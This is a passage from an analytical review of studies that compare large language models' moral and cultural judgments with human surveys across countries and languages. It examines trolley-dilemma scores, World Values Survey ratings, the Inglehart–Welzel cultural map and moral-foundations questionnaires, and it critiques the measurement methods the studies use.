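With the human shares in the table, a model that chose at random would score about 0.53, slightly better than the best of the 19 models. A model that always chose what most people chose would score 0.79, much worse than random choice, even though all six of its preferences would point the same way as people's. A model can therefore get a high score by making the majority's choice too consistently. GPT-4o mini's 1.45 is too high to come from this alone, so some of its preferences must also be reversed or missing.

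Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, also note that the score rewards less extreme decisions. They averaged the probabilities that a model gave the two options instead of counting its final choices, so a model that is unsure between the options gets a less extreme result. They tested seven open models, including newer ones such as Gemma 4, on MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries. Before any adjustment, scores ranged from 0.403 for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, to 0.849 for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the seven and the furthest from people. That is surprising because bin Ahmad and Takemoto had found Llama 3.3 70B among the models closest to people. Dao-Sy and colleagues ran it in a compressed form and in each country's own language, and it spared the larger group less often than people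 do.

### Why English has no advantage

Jin and colleagues found no tendency for models to match people best in English and worse in languages with fewer speakers and less text, as would be expected if the models had simply absorbed English speakers' preferences. For Llama 3.1 70B, misalignment was 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, but 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. For all 19 models, the correlation between a language's number of speakers and its misalignment score was within 0.09 of zero.

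The model had far more English than Luxembourgish text to learn from, but its English answers were further from the human data than its Luxembourgish ones. This counts against a simple version of the Western view, in which more English text produces a closer match with English speakers' morality. Western visitors, like others, favor women only mildly, so the model's main fault, its strong preference for women, is not a Western trait.

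The evidence has two weaknesses. First, number of speakers is a poor proxy for amount of training text. Russian has only about three times as many speakers as Tamil, but a far larger lead in typical training data. Second, poor understanding of a language can improve a model's score, because guessing brings any score worse than 0.53 down toward that figure. In a group of 17 languages that includes Luxembourgish, Kazakh and Zulu, Llama 3.1 70B saved fit people over less fit people only about half the time. It may have been indifferent to fitness in those languages, or it may have been partly guessing. Guessing could hide a real disadvantage for speakers of smaller languages.

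Translation adds further noise. Jin and colleagues had people rate the translations in 44 languages. Most conveyed at least a substantial part of the meaning, but many languages had a single rater, and the Amharic translations averaged only 2 out of 5. They also recorded models' answers by language but people's answers by country, so any comparison between them uses English for both the United States and Nigeria, and Spanish for both Spain and Mexico.

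In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) used the Moral Machine website's own texts in its ten languages instead of machine-translating the dilemmas. They gave models 6,500 dilemmas and told each model it was a self-driving car. Seven models gave enough usable answers, and three of those chose more or less at random.

If a model had learned each culture's morality along with its language, its answers should fall into something like the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters found among people. None of the models reproduced these clusters. Spanish was the only language representing the Southern cluster, and in every model the Spanish answers were too close to those in Western languages to form a separate cluster. Vida and colleagues suspect this is because much of the Spanish training text comes from Spain, which they count as culturally Western. The test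 is coarse because one language represents a whole cluster, but its result matches MultiTP's finding that prompting a model in a language does not reliably produce the preferences of the people who speak it.

The random models, which behave like the coin in the earlier calculations, did rather well on the error measure that Vida and colleagues used. Their errors were 0.32 to 0.34, lower than those of GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model (0.37 to 0.39) and close to that of the best model, Gemini 1.0 Pro (0.30).

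Llama 3 70B had the worst result, 0.67, and preferred to save pets, smaller groups, passengers and people of low status. In MultiTP, the same model saved humans in 93.8% of cases and the larger group in 83.2%. Vida and colleagues noticed a similar contradiction between their results for GPT-3.5 and Takemoto's, and they suspect that the wording of the prompts caused it. Llama likely misread the two options as groups to save when they described groups to hit, which would explain why all four of its clear preferences were the opposite of people's. Until someone tests this, a reversal that appears under only one wording is weak evidence about a model's morality.

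### Whether models track differences between countries

A model's answers can be equally far from those of people everywhere and still reflect none of the differences between people in different places. Ng and Kasneci tested for those differences directly, using scenarios in which a robot must decide whom to help first instead of ones in which a car must kill someone. For example, the robot can calm either three distressed residents or one in a care home, or give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient in a clinic.

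The researchers wrote nine such scenarios about group size, age and status, and gave them to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. They tested each model in English for the United States, Spanish for Mexico, Chinese for China and Japanese for Japan. They used four kinds of prompt and repeated each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

For each pair of countries, Ng and Kasneci checked whether the model showed the stronger preference where people have the stronger preference. American visitors to the Moral Machine favor larger groups more strongly than Japanese visitors do. A model that helps the larger group 90% of the time in English and 70% in Japanese gets this pair right. One that does the reverse gets it wrong, and one that always helps the larger group in both languages produces a tie. The overall measure is Kendall's τ:

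τ = (pairs right − pairs wrong) / all pairs.

Over 864 pairs, τ was +0.086, where 1 would be a perfect match. The models got only about 74 more pairs right than wrong.

Even this small figure overstates how well the models did, because one of the four kinds of prompt described the country's tendency to the model, for example that people there often favor saving more people. Those prompts gave a τ of +0.319. Plain prompts and prompts that named the country each gave +0.051, and prompts that also asked the model to reason step by step gave −0.079. Without the prompts that described the tendency, the average is about 0.01.

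The models failed in different ways on group size and status. On group size, nearly half of all results were identical in all four languages, as were 83% of GPT-4o's. This is an extreme case of *compression*, in which a model's answers differ less between countries or languages than people's do. GPT-4o applied a preference that all four countries share, but at full strength in every language. On status, the models distinguished between countries but put them in the wrong order about as often as the right one. Mistral Large was the exception overall, with a τ of +0.315, and Ng and Kasneci could not explain why because little about its training is public.

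The models also differed on status. In English, DeepSeek R1 almost always favored the person of lower status, while Gemini usually favored the one of higher status. GPT-4o nearly always chose the homeless patient over the chief executive, but it put a celebrity ahead of an ordinary traveler in the dilemma about a robot rebooking tickets. Because its preference changed with the scenario, a single average score for status would not describe either choice accurately.

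Ng and Kasneci report that models were calibrated nearly twice as well in Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. This holds if we count only results that got the order of countries mostly right and took the same side as people. The comparison changes if we count every result with a mostly correct order, whichever side the model took.

| Share of results | English (US) | Spanish (Mexico) | Chinese (China) | Japanese (Japan) |
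|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order and same side as people | 31% | 32% | 19% | 17% |
| Right order, either side | 39% | 40% | 37% | 44% |

By the second count, the Western advantage disappears and Japanese comes first. In Chinese and Japanese, models often shifted toward the weaker preferences people have there, but went too far and favored the smaller group, the older person or the person of lower status. The success in English is also partly luck, because most of it came from models that chose the same side at least 96 times out of 100. A model that always spares the larger group in English will correctly rank Americans above Japanese on this preference if it does so even slightly less often in Japanese, even if it has learned nothing about either country.

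So the claim of a Western advantage in this study and MultiTP's finding of no advantage for widely spoken languages are compatible. They measure different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose people in country A save the larger group 80% of the time and people in country B 72%, and a model does so 95% of the time in both languages. Its errors on this attribute are 0.15 and 0.23. If its errors on the other five attributes come to 0.50 in each language, its misalignment scores are

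√(0.50² + 0.15²) = 0.52 and √(0.50² + 0.23²) = 0.55.

The scores are nearly the same, so they show no sign of inequality between the languages. But the model treats the two countries identically, so the similar scores are not evidence that it tracks the difference between them. In the misalignment score, the model's large errors, such as an exaggerated preference for women, outweigh the modest differences between countries, and τ does not measure the size of errors.

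The two studies also use different material. MultiTP has fatal crashes in 107 languages, while Ng and Kasneci use four languages and nine situations in which nobody needs to die. Ng and Kasneci assume that if people in a country strongly prefer saving the young from a car, they would also strongly prefer helping the young first, but acknowledge that they cannot verify this. They always listed the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status first, though lowering all the results slightly to allow for a bias toward the first option hardly changed τ.

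Neither result fits a model that has learned the morality of each country it serves. The models uniformly favor the larger group, as people everywhere do, which fits the shared-morality view, but the strength of that preference fits the post-training view.

### Do forced choices invent preferences?

All these studies give the model two options, as the website gave its visitors, with no way to say that the difference between two people shouldn't count. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this format hid a preference for equality in the human experiment. When they let people choose a car that treats everyone equally, most did so for differences such as gender and social status.

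Awad and colleagues defended their method in a published reply, arguing that a forced choice does leave some room for indifference. A visitor who considers gender irrelevant can decide by the traffic light instead, or at random, and if everyone did so the AMCE for gender would be zero. It is in fact small for women over men, but it is 0.49 for age, which indifferent visitors could not have produced. Both findings can hold, because people may want cars to ignore age but still want a car to spare the child if it has to hit someone. The Moral Machine measures only the second preference, so it is a poor guide to what people want engineers to build.

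The format may make a model give an answer when it has no view. If so, small changes to the question should change the answer. Jin and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in five ways for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, and in 75.9% of cases at least four of the five versions got the same answer. Swapping the order of the options changed few answers in most of the 19 models, though GPT-3 was consistent only 87% of the time. The choices are therefore not arbitrary, but about a quarter of them depended noticeably on phrasing. The contradictory results for Llama 3 70B also show that a larger change of wording may reverse a preference.

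Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied everyday conflicts rather than car dilemmas. They collected 129,156 judgments from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, varying how the story was told and how the task was set, including a version without fixed answer options. Verdicts changed most easily in conflicts where nobody was to blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the story and the task help to produce the verdict. By analogy, we should trust a model's forced choice between five lives and one more than its choice between an athlete and an overweight man.

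The objection also affects what counts as agreement with people. Models often decline such questions, and a model that won't choose between a man and a woman adds nothing to an AMCE. But on Bigman and Gray's evidence, that model may be closer to what most people would say if they weren't forced to choose than a model that matches the human average exactly.

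## Whose side models take where countries disagree

Respondents to the World Values Survey can rate divorce, for example, anywhere from 1 to 10, whereas the car dilemmas force a choice. A model without a firm verdict can therefore give a middle rating, and if a model agrees with Swedes rather than Nigerians, its rating will show it.

In 2023, researchers began comparing models' default answers with surveys from many countries. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compiled it and found that a model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. But the set covers opinions of every kind, and an average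 over so many questions can't show whether a model treats bribery differently from abortion.

### Thirteen acts in every survey language

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked at the moral questions separately. They used the thirteen of the survey's nineteen acts that the European Values Study also asks about in the same words. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, each question ten times in every language that the surveys' interviewers had used. The prompts named no country or persona, so the answers are the model's default judgments.

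Each country's score was the average of the model's ratings in the languages used for interviews there, weighted by each language's share of the interviews. In Kenya, 86% of interviews were in English and 14% in Swahili. With made-up ratings of 8 in English and 3 in Swahili, Kenya's score for an act would be 0.86 × 8 + 0.14 × 3 = 7.3.

The model's scores were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries, whether measured by the correlation across the thirteen acts or by the average gap between the model's rating and the public's. The average gap also reflects how high or low the ratings are, which the correlations in *Which Humans?* did not capture.

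Vicario and colleagues then grouped the acts by the model's errors, which gave four groups. For each act and country, they subtracted the model's rating from the public's, and they put together acts whose gaps varied similarly from country to country.

| Group | Acts | National publics | gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-civic acts | Claiming benefits without a right to them, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Mostly disapprove | Condemns them almost everywhere, more than people do |
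| Personal and bioethical matters | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Differ widely, with WEIRD publics more accepting | Ratings gather in the range of WEIRD countries |
| Public order | Suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | Differ widely, even among WEIRD countries | Mixed |
| Political violence | Political violence only | Disapprove nearly everywhere | More accepting, and varies more than people do |

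The first two groups closely match the two that Vauclair and Fischer found in human answers, although the method here used only the pattern of the model's errors. The fourth group is a single question, so it shows much less about models in general.

The model rates bribery and cheating near the bottom of the scale in almost every language. Vicario and colleagues call this a norm-enforcing bias, but the model's standard may be no stricter than an ordinary person's. In Germany, 82% of respondents gave bribery a 1, so a model that always gives the most common answer will look stricter than the German average while agreeing with most Germans. Its answers will still vary less than theirs, since a model that reproduced the spread of German opinion would give some other number about twice in ten queries.

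On personal and bioethical matters, the model's ratings vary much less than people's do and are close to those of WEIRD publics. The gaps between model and public are therefore small in WEIRD countries and large elsewhere. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of these gaps. Its results section describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries. But the gaps in those countries are mostly negative, and under the formula in the paper's appendix (the public's rating minus the model's), a negative gap means that the model is more accepting. The discussion also supports this reading, since a model that rates abortion as WEIRD publics do should be more accepting than publics that approve of it less. It is more likely that the model is more accepting than people outside WEIRD countries, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

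The paper's findings on public order have a similar problem. The results section reports that the model was consistently more accepting than people in non-WEIRD countries, but the discussion reports no strong or systematic distortion along cultural lines. The three acts in this group also have little in common. Many people who accept the death penalty reject suicide, so averaging over the group hides larger differences between acts than averaging over bribery and tax fraud.

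People almost everywhere agree in rejecting political violence, yet the model, surprisingly, rated it in the middle of the scale in many languages and at an extreme in others. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the rating depends on how the model interprets the phrase. It could cover a riot, an assassination or an uprising against a dictator, and the survey's translations may suggest different ones.

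### How the model brings countries closer together

Vicario and colleagues also measured compression. They defined the distance between two countries as

distance = √[(sum of squared differences in rating) / (number of acts)],

and calculated it once from the survey and once from the model's answers. Suppose one public rates bribery, homosexuality and abortion at 1.5, 8 and 7, and another rates all three at 2. The distance between them is √[(0.5² + 6² + 5²)/3] = 4.5. If the model gives 1, 8 and 6 in the first country's language and 1, 6 and 5 in the second's, its distance is √[(0² + 2² + 1²)/3] = 1.3, so it has removed most of the difference.

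In the real data, WEIRD countries moved closer to much of the rest of the world, mostly on the personal and bioethical questions. Distances within the WEIRD group and within the other group grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. Random differences between translations could explain that growth, because they increase the distance between countries whether or not their people disagree.

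As in MultiTP, the model gives the same answers for countries that share a language, which accounts for some of the compression. Interviewers used only Spanish in twelve countries, including Mexico and Uruguay, and only Arabic in seven. Most interviews in Kenya and more than half of those in Nigeria were in English, so both countries' scores consist largely of answers the model also gives for Britain. Shared languages can't explain why countries such as Indonesia or Turkey would move toward the West, since the model answered for them in languages that no Western country's survey used.

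### What the four groups mean for the three views

Compressing the differences between countries doesn't by itself favor any of the three views. A model that gave everyone the same verdict would erase those differences whatever the verdict was, so the evidence for one view over another has to come from where the model's ratings fall on the scale.

On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, gpt-4o-mini's ratings favor the view that its morality is Western. The shared-morality view predicted ratings that were moderate or leaned toward different regions on different questions, but the model's ratings fall within the range of Western countries. That range is wide, however. Swedes accept abortion far more often than Americans do, and Vicario and colleagues give no average that would show where the model falls between them. A rating near the American end would be fairly moderate by world standards,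 so it would also fit the shared-morality view.

The Western and shared-morality views predict the same verdict on bribery and cheating, so only the strength of the model's condemnation is informative. A rating of 1 is lower than any country's rating, so it must come from something other than a weighted average of them. The model may have learned to give the most common answer, or its post-training may have taught it to condemn dishonesty without exception.

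By the same reasoning, the rating of 5 for political violence is hard to explain on either view, since no mixture of low ratings gives a 5. A habit of answering "it depends" could produce that rating, and companies do train models to avoid taking sides on political subjects. But it would be strange for training that makes models so firm about fare-dodging to have this effect. With one question and one small model, it is just as likely that the model misunderstood the question.

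The main limitation is the choice of model, gpt-4o-mini. It had the worst score of the nineteen models that Jin and colleagues tested on trolley problems, so it may be unusual. It is also more than two years old.

### The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map

More models have taken a shorter test that places each of them on the *Inglehart–Welzel cultural map*. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised the map to show how societies differ along two dimensions. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), its coordinates come from ten indicators in the World Values Survey.

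The vertical axis runs from *traditional* to *secular-rational* values. A country is lower if its people consider God important, are proud of their nation, want more respect for authority, reject abortion, and would rather teach children obedience and faith than independence and determination. The horizontal axis runs from *survival* to *self-expression* values. A country is further to the right if its people are happy, trust others, sign petitions, accept homosexuality, and put free speech and a say in government ahead of order and stable prices. Protestant European countries are high on both axes. The United States is also far to the right but more traditional than they are, and many African and Muslim-majority countries are low on both axes.

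To draw the map, researchers standardize each country's average answers and use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that best capture the differences between countries. The two leading sums, PC₁ and PC₂, are then rescaled to fit the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01.

A model that answers the same ten questions gets its own x and y from the same weights.

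Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the map this way. All five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, became a standard citation for the view that models lean Western, but it only tested models from one American company.

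*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) has the newest default placements. It repeated the test with twelve models, including some from China and one built for Arabic speakers. Nguyen and Ahmad queried them between May and July 2026, though most were small, older models. The table gives some of the positions.

| Model | Developer's country | Survival to self-expression (x) | Traditional to secular-rational (y) |
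|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models that answered enough questions were on the self-expression side of the map. Their average position was (2.97, 0.59), close to the earlier study's (3.35, 0.50). Nguyen and Ahmad describe that earlier figure in one place as the average of the study's GPT models and in another as the position of GPT-4o. But the models differed widely on the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular values, with positions from −1.72 to 3.96.

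Even a model's horizontal position only partly reflects its moral views. Two of the ten questions ask whether an act is justifiable, and only the one on homosexuality belongs mainly to the horizontal axis. Another question on that axis asks how happy the respondent is. An assistant trained to be cheerful, trusting and supportive of civic participation would move to the right on the map even if it had no view of homosexuality.

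The prompts also make the answers hard to interpret. They told the models that they were "an average human being", "a typical person" or something similar, so the answers fall somewhere between default judgments and predictions of what people in general would say. As predictions, they are poor. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, all rated homosexuality at 10, which a country's average could reach only if every respondent gave that answer.

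This rating leans the same way as Western opinion but is more extreme. It is closer to full acceptance than the average of any public, including Sweden's, and gpt-4o-mini's rating of bribery is likewise closer to full rejection. Both ratings are at the end of the scale that most people in Western Europe lean toward. Their extremity could come from post-training or from a tendency to give the most common answer.

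Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating of homosexuality, by contrast, changed in 25 of 29 rewordings of the prompt, but the standard deviation was only 1.23 points, so most of the changes were small. Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B.

Nguyen and Ahmad summarize such instability in a noise-to-signal ratio. They add the standard deviation of a model's answers over repeated runs to the standard deviation over rewordings, then divide the sum by the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, with abortion the least reliable question. This is a good reason not to rank models by their coordinates, but a weaker objection to the claim that models lean Western, because the denominator measures how much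 models differ from each other, not how far their answers are from Nigeria's. If all models gave nearly the same Western answer, the denominator would be tiny and the ratio large.

### Refusals and indirect questions

Two of the twelve models have no position on the map. Llama 3.1 8B declined to rate homosexuality or abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt, and AceGPT-7B, the model for Arabic speakers, declined to answer the question about national pride. For illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This placed the model nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby, but Nguyen and Ahmad warn against relying on the filled-in answer.

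Refusals remove the questions on which the three views differ most. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* left out homosexuality and abortion because models might refuse to answer, although countries disagree strongly about both. Any average over the remaining questions then understates how much models and people disagree. A refusal to rate abortion is also a result, and it fits the post-training view, which predicted that some models would decline where almost any survey respondent picks a number.

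Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned the map's questions into practical decisions to get around refusals. For example, the question of how important religion is became whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They presented the two options in random order and recorded the probabilities that Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B gave to each.

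When the researchers asked the survey questions directly, the models clustered in the Western part of the map, but many of the answers were evasive. About 40% of Qwen's were a 5 or a 6 on a ten-point scale. When the models had to make practical decisions instead, all three landed further toward secular and self-expression values. The middle ratings may reflect caution and understate a leaning that appears when the model has to choose. The two tests may also measure different things, since someone can value religion highly and still prefer elective holidays. Dang and colleagues gave both versions to 65 people in Vietnam, and answers to the two were significantly related for only six of the ten topics.

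Not every model leaned Western from the start. Johnson found that PaLM, Google's 2022 model trained mostly on English text, leaned toward calling abortion unjustifiable. This suggests that later training contributed to the Western lean, though the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

### Models from outside the West

If a model's values come from the society that built it, Chinese and Russian models should judge contested matters differently from American ones. The broadest recent test, *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), gave twenty models 224 short scenarios. Each scenario offered two legitimate courses of action, one more traditional and one more secular or *emancipative*, which means favoring autonomy, choice, equality and a voice for everyone. These contrasts are versions of the map's two axes, but the scenarios are new, and Gemini 2.5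 Flash wrote them.

The table gives the share of answers that were the second option, averaged over the four roles in which each model answered. In 141 scenarios, an automatic check could identify which option expressed the secular or emancipative value, and it was the second option in 129 of them.

| Model | Developer's country | Share choosing the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 0.84 |
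| Mistral Medium 3.1 | France | 0.78 |
| GigaChat-2-Pro | Russia | 0.68 |
| YandexGPT | Russia | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.57 |

The Russian and Chinese models score in the middle, and American models score both above and below them. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor predictor of its score. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model inherits the morality of its home country. It is easier to explain if developers everywhere train on similar text or copy each other's models.

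The comparison is weaker because Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order in the main test. A model with a slight preference for whichever option comes second would look more secular and emancipative than it is. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records are incomplete. No people answered the scenarios either, so we can't tell from a share of 0.66 whether DeepSeek is closer to Chinese or American opinion.

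On average, models chose the secular or emancipative option in 80% of cases when judging someone else's behavior, but in only 57% when acting as agents themselves. A model may defend a person's right to defy convention and still act conventionally on that person's behalf. Survey questions call for judgments of other people's acts, so they probably elicit models' most permissive answers.

Claude's results also show how much the format can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second on both axes in every role, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the least self-expressive models on the cultural map. The versions and questions differ, but Dang and colleagues found a similar contrast between direct questions and practical decisions. Anthropic instructs Claude to normally keep its opinions on divisive subjects to itself, which might moderate its ratings without affecting its choices in a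 scenario.

Studies with other material disagree about how much a model's origin matters. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) tested models in their developers' languages and compared them with Geert Hofstede's scores for national cultures. Qwen was close to the Chinese scores on every dimension. DeepSeek was more like the American models in its low acceptance of unequal power, and was the most indulgent model. The study suggests that DeepSeek's developers may have had international users in mind.

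In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found clearer regional differences. Models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West differed in whom they portrayed favorably. But these differences may not extend to moral questions such as divorce, because a Chinese company has obvious reasons to control what its model says about politicians more closely than what it says about divorce.

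Wedgwood and colleagues compared Qwen3-235B with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 101 questions from the survey, 24 of them on morality and worldview. They measured how far each model's English answers were from people's answers in seven languages, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen and Claude were both at 0.31, GPT-5.4 at 0.34 and Gemini at 0.36. Qwen, the Chinese model, was therefore about as far from people overall as the American ones.

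Disagreement among people inflates these distances. If respondents divide evenly among four ordered options, a model that picks one of the two middle options is still 0.33 away from them on average. The distances can show that the models are similar to each other, but not that any of them is far from the typical respondent.

A search found no tests of how models from the second half of 2026, such as GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, judge these questions by default, though some may exist. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed other recent models on the map, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but it asked them to answer for particular countries and years, so their answers are forecasts rather than default judgments.

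### Advice on family and work

People are more likely to ask a chatbot whether they should leave their husband than to ask it to rate divorce from 1 to 10. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata tested such advice by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage, duty to parents and disagreement with a manager. The audit covered ten countries and collected 840 answers.

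Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged their scores. He matched each dilemma to a question from the World Values Survey and converted the country's average answer to the same range:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country's average − lowest possible answer) / (highest − lowest possible answer).

The gap is the advice score minus the anchor. For a dilemma about a woman's career after marriage, the Indian anchor was 2.08, so advice scoring 3.9 is 1.82 points more individualist than Indian opinion.

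The models' advice was on average more individualist than the survey anchors, with a gap of +0.76. The gap was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. It was largest in Nigeria (+1.85), followed by India (+0.82), while advice to Japanese users was less individualist than the anchors (−0.43). The models were most individualist about women's careers and marriage, and slightly more deferential than the anchors on whether to challenge a manager (−0.26).

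Jeripity Venkata concludes that models give Western advice to everyone, but the German result doesn't fit this well. The gap in Germany was +0.68, nearly as large as in India. If the models simply shared Western values, their advice should have been close to German opinion. Either models are more individualist than even Western publics, which would be consistent with the post-training view, or a 4 from the AI judges doesn't mean the same as a 4 on the converted survey scale.

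The scoring makes the second explanation plausible. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, so they shared about a third of their variation, and no human scored the advice. A survey answer about divorce in general also differs from advice to one unhappy person, since someone who disapproves of divorce may still recommend it in a bad marriage.

Most of the answers aren't default judgments, either, because in 540 of the 840 cases the prompt contained a sentence such as "I am from India." Nigeria poses another problem because its prompts were in English. Without a country label, they are identical to the American ones, so the models should give nearly the same advice, and any difference between the two countries' gaps comes from the anchors.

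The anchors may be wrong. The audit labels its divorce question Q45, but in the seventh wave of the survey, divorce is Q185, and Q45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Several other question numbers also don't match their descriptions. If these are more than typing errors, the audit compared advice about marriage with opinions on authority. That could explain why Japan has the most individualist anchor of the ten countries, since Japanese respondents are unusually reluctant to welcome more respect for authority. In the King's College London figures, Germans are more accepting of divorce than Japanese respondents are. Until someone checks the anchors, the gaps for individual countries are unreliable.

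Didenko and colleagues independently found the same contrast between family and work without using human anchors. The models they tested chose the secular or emancipative option in 76% of scenarios about family, compared with 58% of those about work. A user asking for advice may therefore get more encouragement to defy her parents than to defy her boss.

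## Whether the language of the question changes the verdict

A user in Cairo can ask a chatbot for advice in Arabic or in English. If the model absorbed each culture's morality from that culture's texts, its answer in Arabic should be closer to the views of Arabic speakers. If the model has a single morality, whether shared, Western or a product of post-training, the language should make no difference. The answer could also change with the language without moving closer to its speakers' views.

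Finding that answers change rules out only the second possibility. To separate the other two, researchers also need to know what speakers of the language think. For each question, they can then calculate

gain = |English answer − speakers' average| − |own-language answer − speakers' average|.

Suppose a model rates an act at 4 in English, while Arabic speakers rate it 2 on average. If the model's answer in Arabic is 3, the gain is 2 − 1 = 1, as the first possibility predicts. An answer of 4 gives a gain of 0, and an answer of 5 gives a gain of −1.

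A positive gain on one question proves little. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with poor Arabic may default to 3, which in this example is closer to the speakers' view. Researchers therefore need many questions, including some on which Arabic speakers give more extreme answers than the model does in English. They also need to repeat questions in the same language to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

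### One questionnaire in eight languages

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, had four models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) 100 times in each of eight languages. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. The questionnaire scores concern for care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match contributions), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each of 36 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue", describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average scores.

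| Language | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.90 | 2.79 | 4.18 | 3.92 | 3.80 | 3.35 |
| French | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.02 | 3.75 | 3.41 | 3.44 |
| Spanish | 4.18 | 2.37 | 3.48 | 3.21 | 3.44 | 2.80 |
| Russian | 4.88 | 2.52 | 4.30 | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.23 |
| Arabic | 3.92 | 3.46 | 3.70 | 3.68 | 3.73 | 3.75 |
| Farsi | 4.02 | 3.45 | 4.01 | 3.89 | 3.95 | 3.85 |
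| Chinese | 4.20 | 2.56 | 3.57 | 3.21 | 3.51 | 2.72 |
| Japanese | 4.95 | 2.84 | 4.55 | 3.61 | 4.04 | 3.57 |

Aksoy concludes that models adapt to each language instead of imposing English norms on all of them. The scores do vary by language, but the four models don't seem to be adapting to the same people. In English, their equality scores range only from 2.67 to 2.99. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini's score rises to 3.46 and the other three fall, Llama's to 1.33. GPT-4o-mini and Llama can't both have moved closer to Arabic speakers' views, because the speakers' average would have to be above 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini to have done so and below 2 for Llama.

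Some of the variation probably has little to do with morality. Three of the four models score lower in Spanish than in English on all six foundations, including opposed ones such as equality and proportionality. This looks like a difference in how the models use the scale, perhaps from the translation of a label such as "describes me fairly well". The order of the foundations is more stable. Care comes first in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and language, which is closer to what we would expect from a single morality.

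Aksoy also compared the models with people, using 100 respondents for each of six languages and leaving out Chinese and Farsi for lack of data. The models came closest to people in English and were further off in Arabic and Japanese. But Aksoy compared each language's answers only with those of its own speakers, so the results don't show whether, for example, the models' Arabic answers were closer to Arabic speakers' views than the models' English answers were.

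*Made-in China, Thinking in America* cites Aksoy's purity scores as evidence that the shifts don't follow the speakers' values. Aksoy reports higher purity scores in Western languages, whereas other research had associated models' Western lean with low purity scores. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Aksoy swaps GPT-4o-mini's purity averages for the two language groups. The correct averages, from the scores above, are 3.47 for Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese, and 3.21 for the other four languages. Aksoy also counts Russian as a WEIRD language, and leaving it out shrinks Llama's purity gap from about 0.2 to 0.03.

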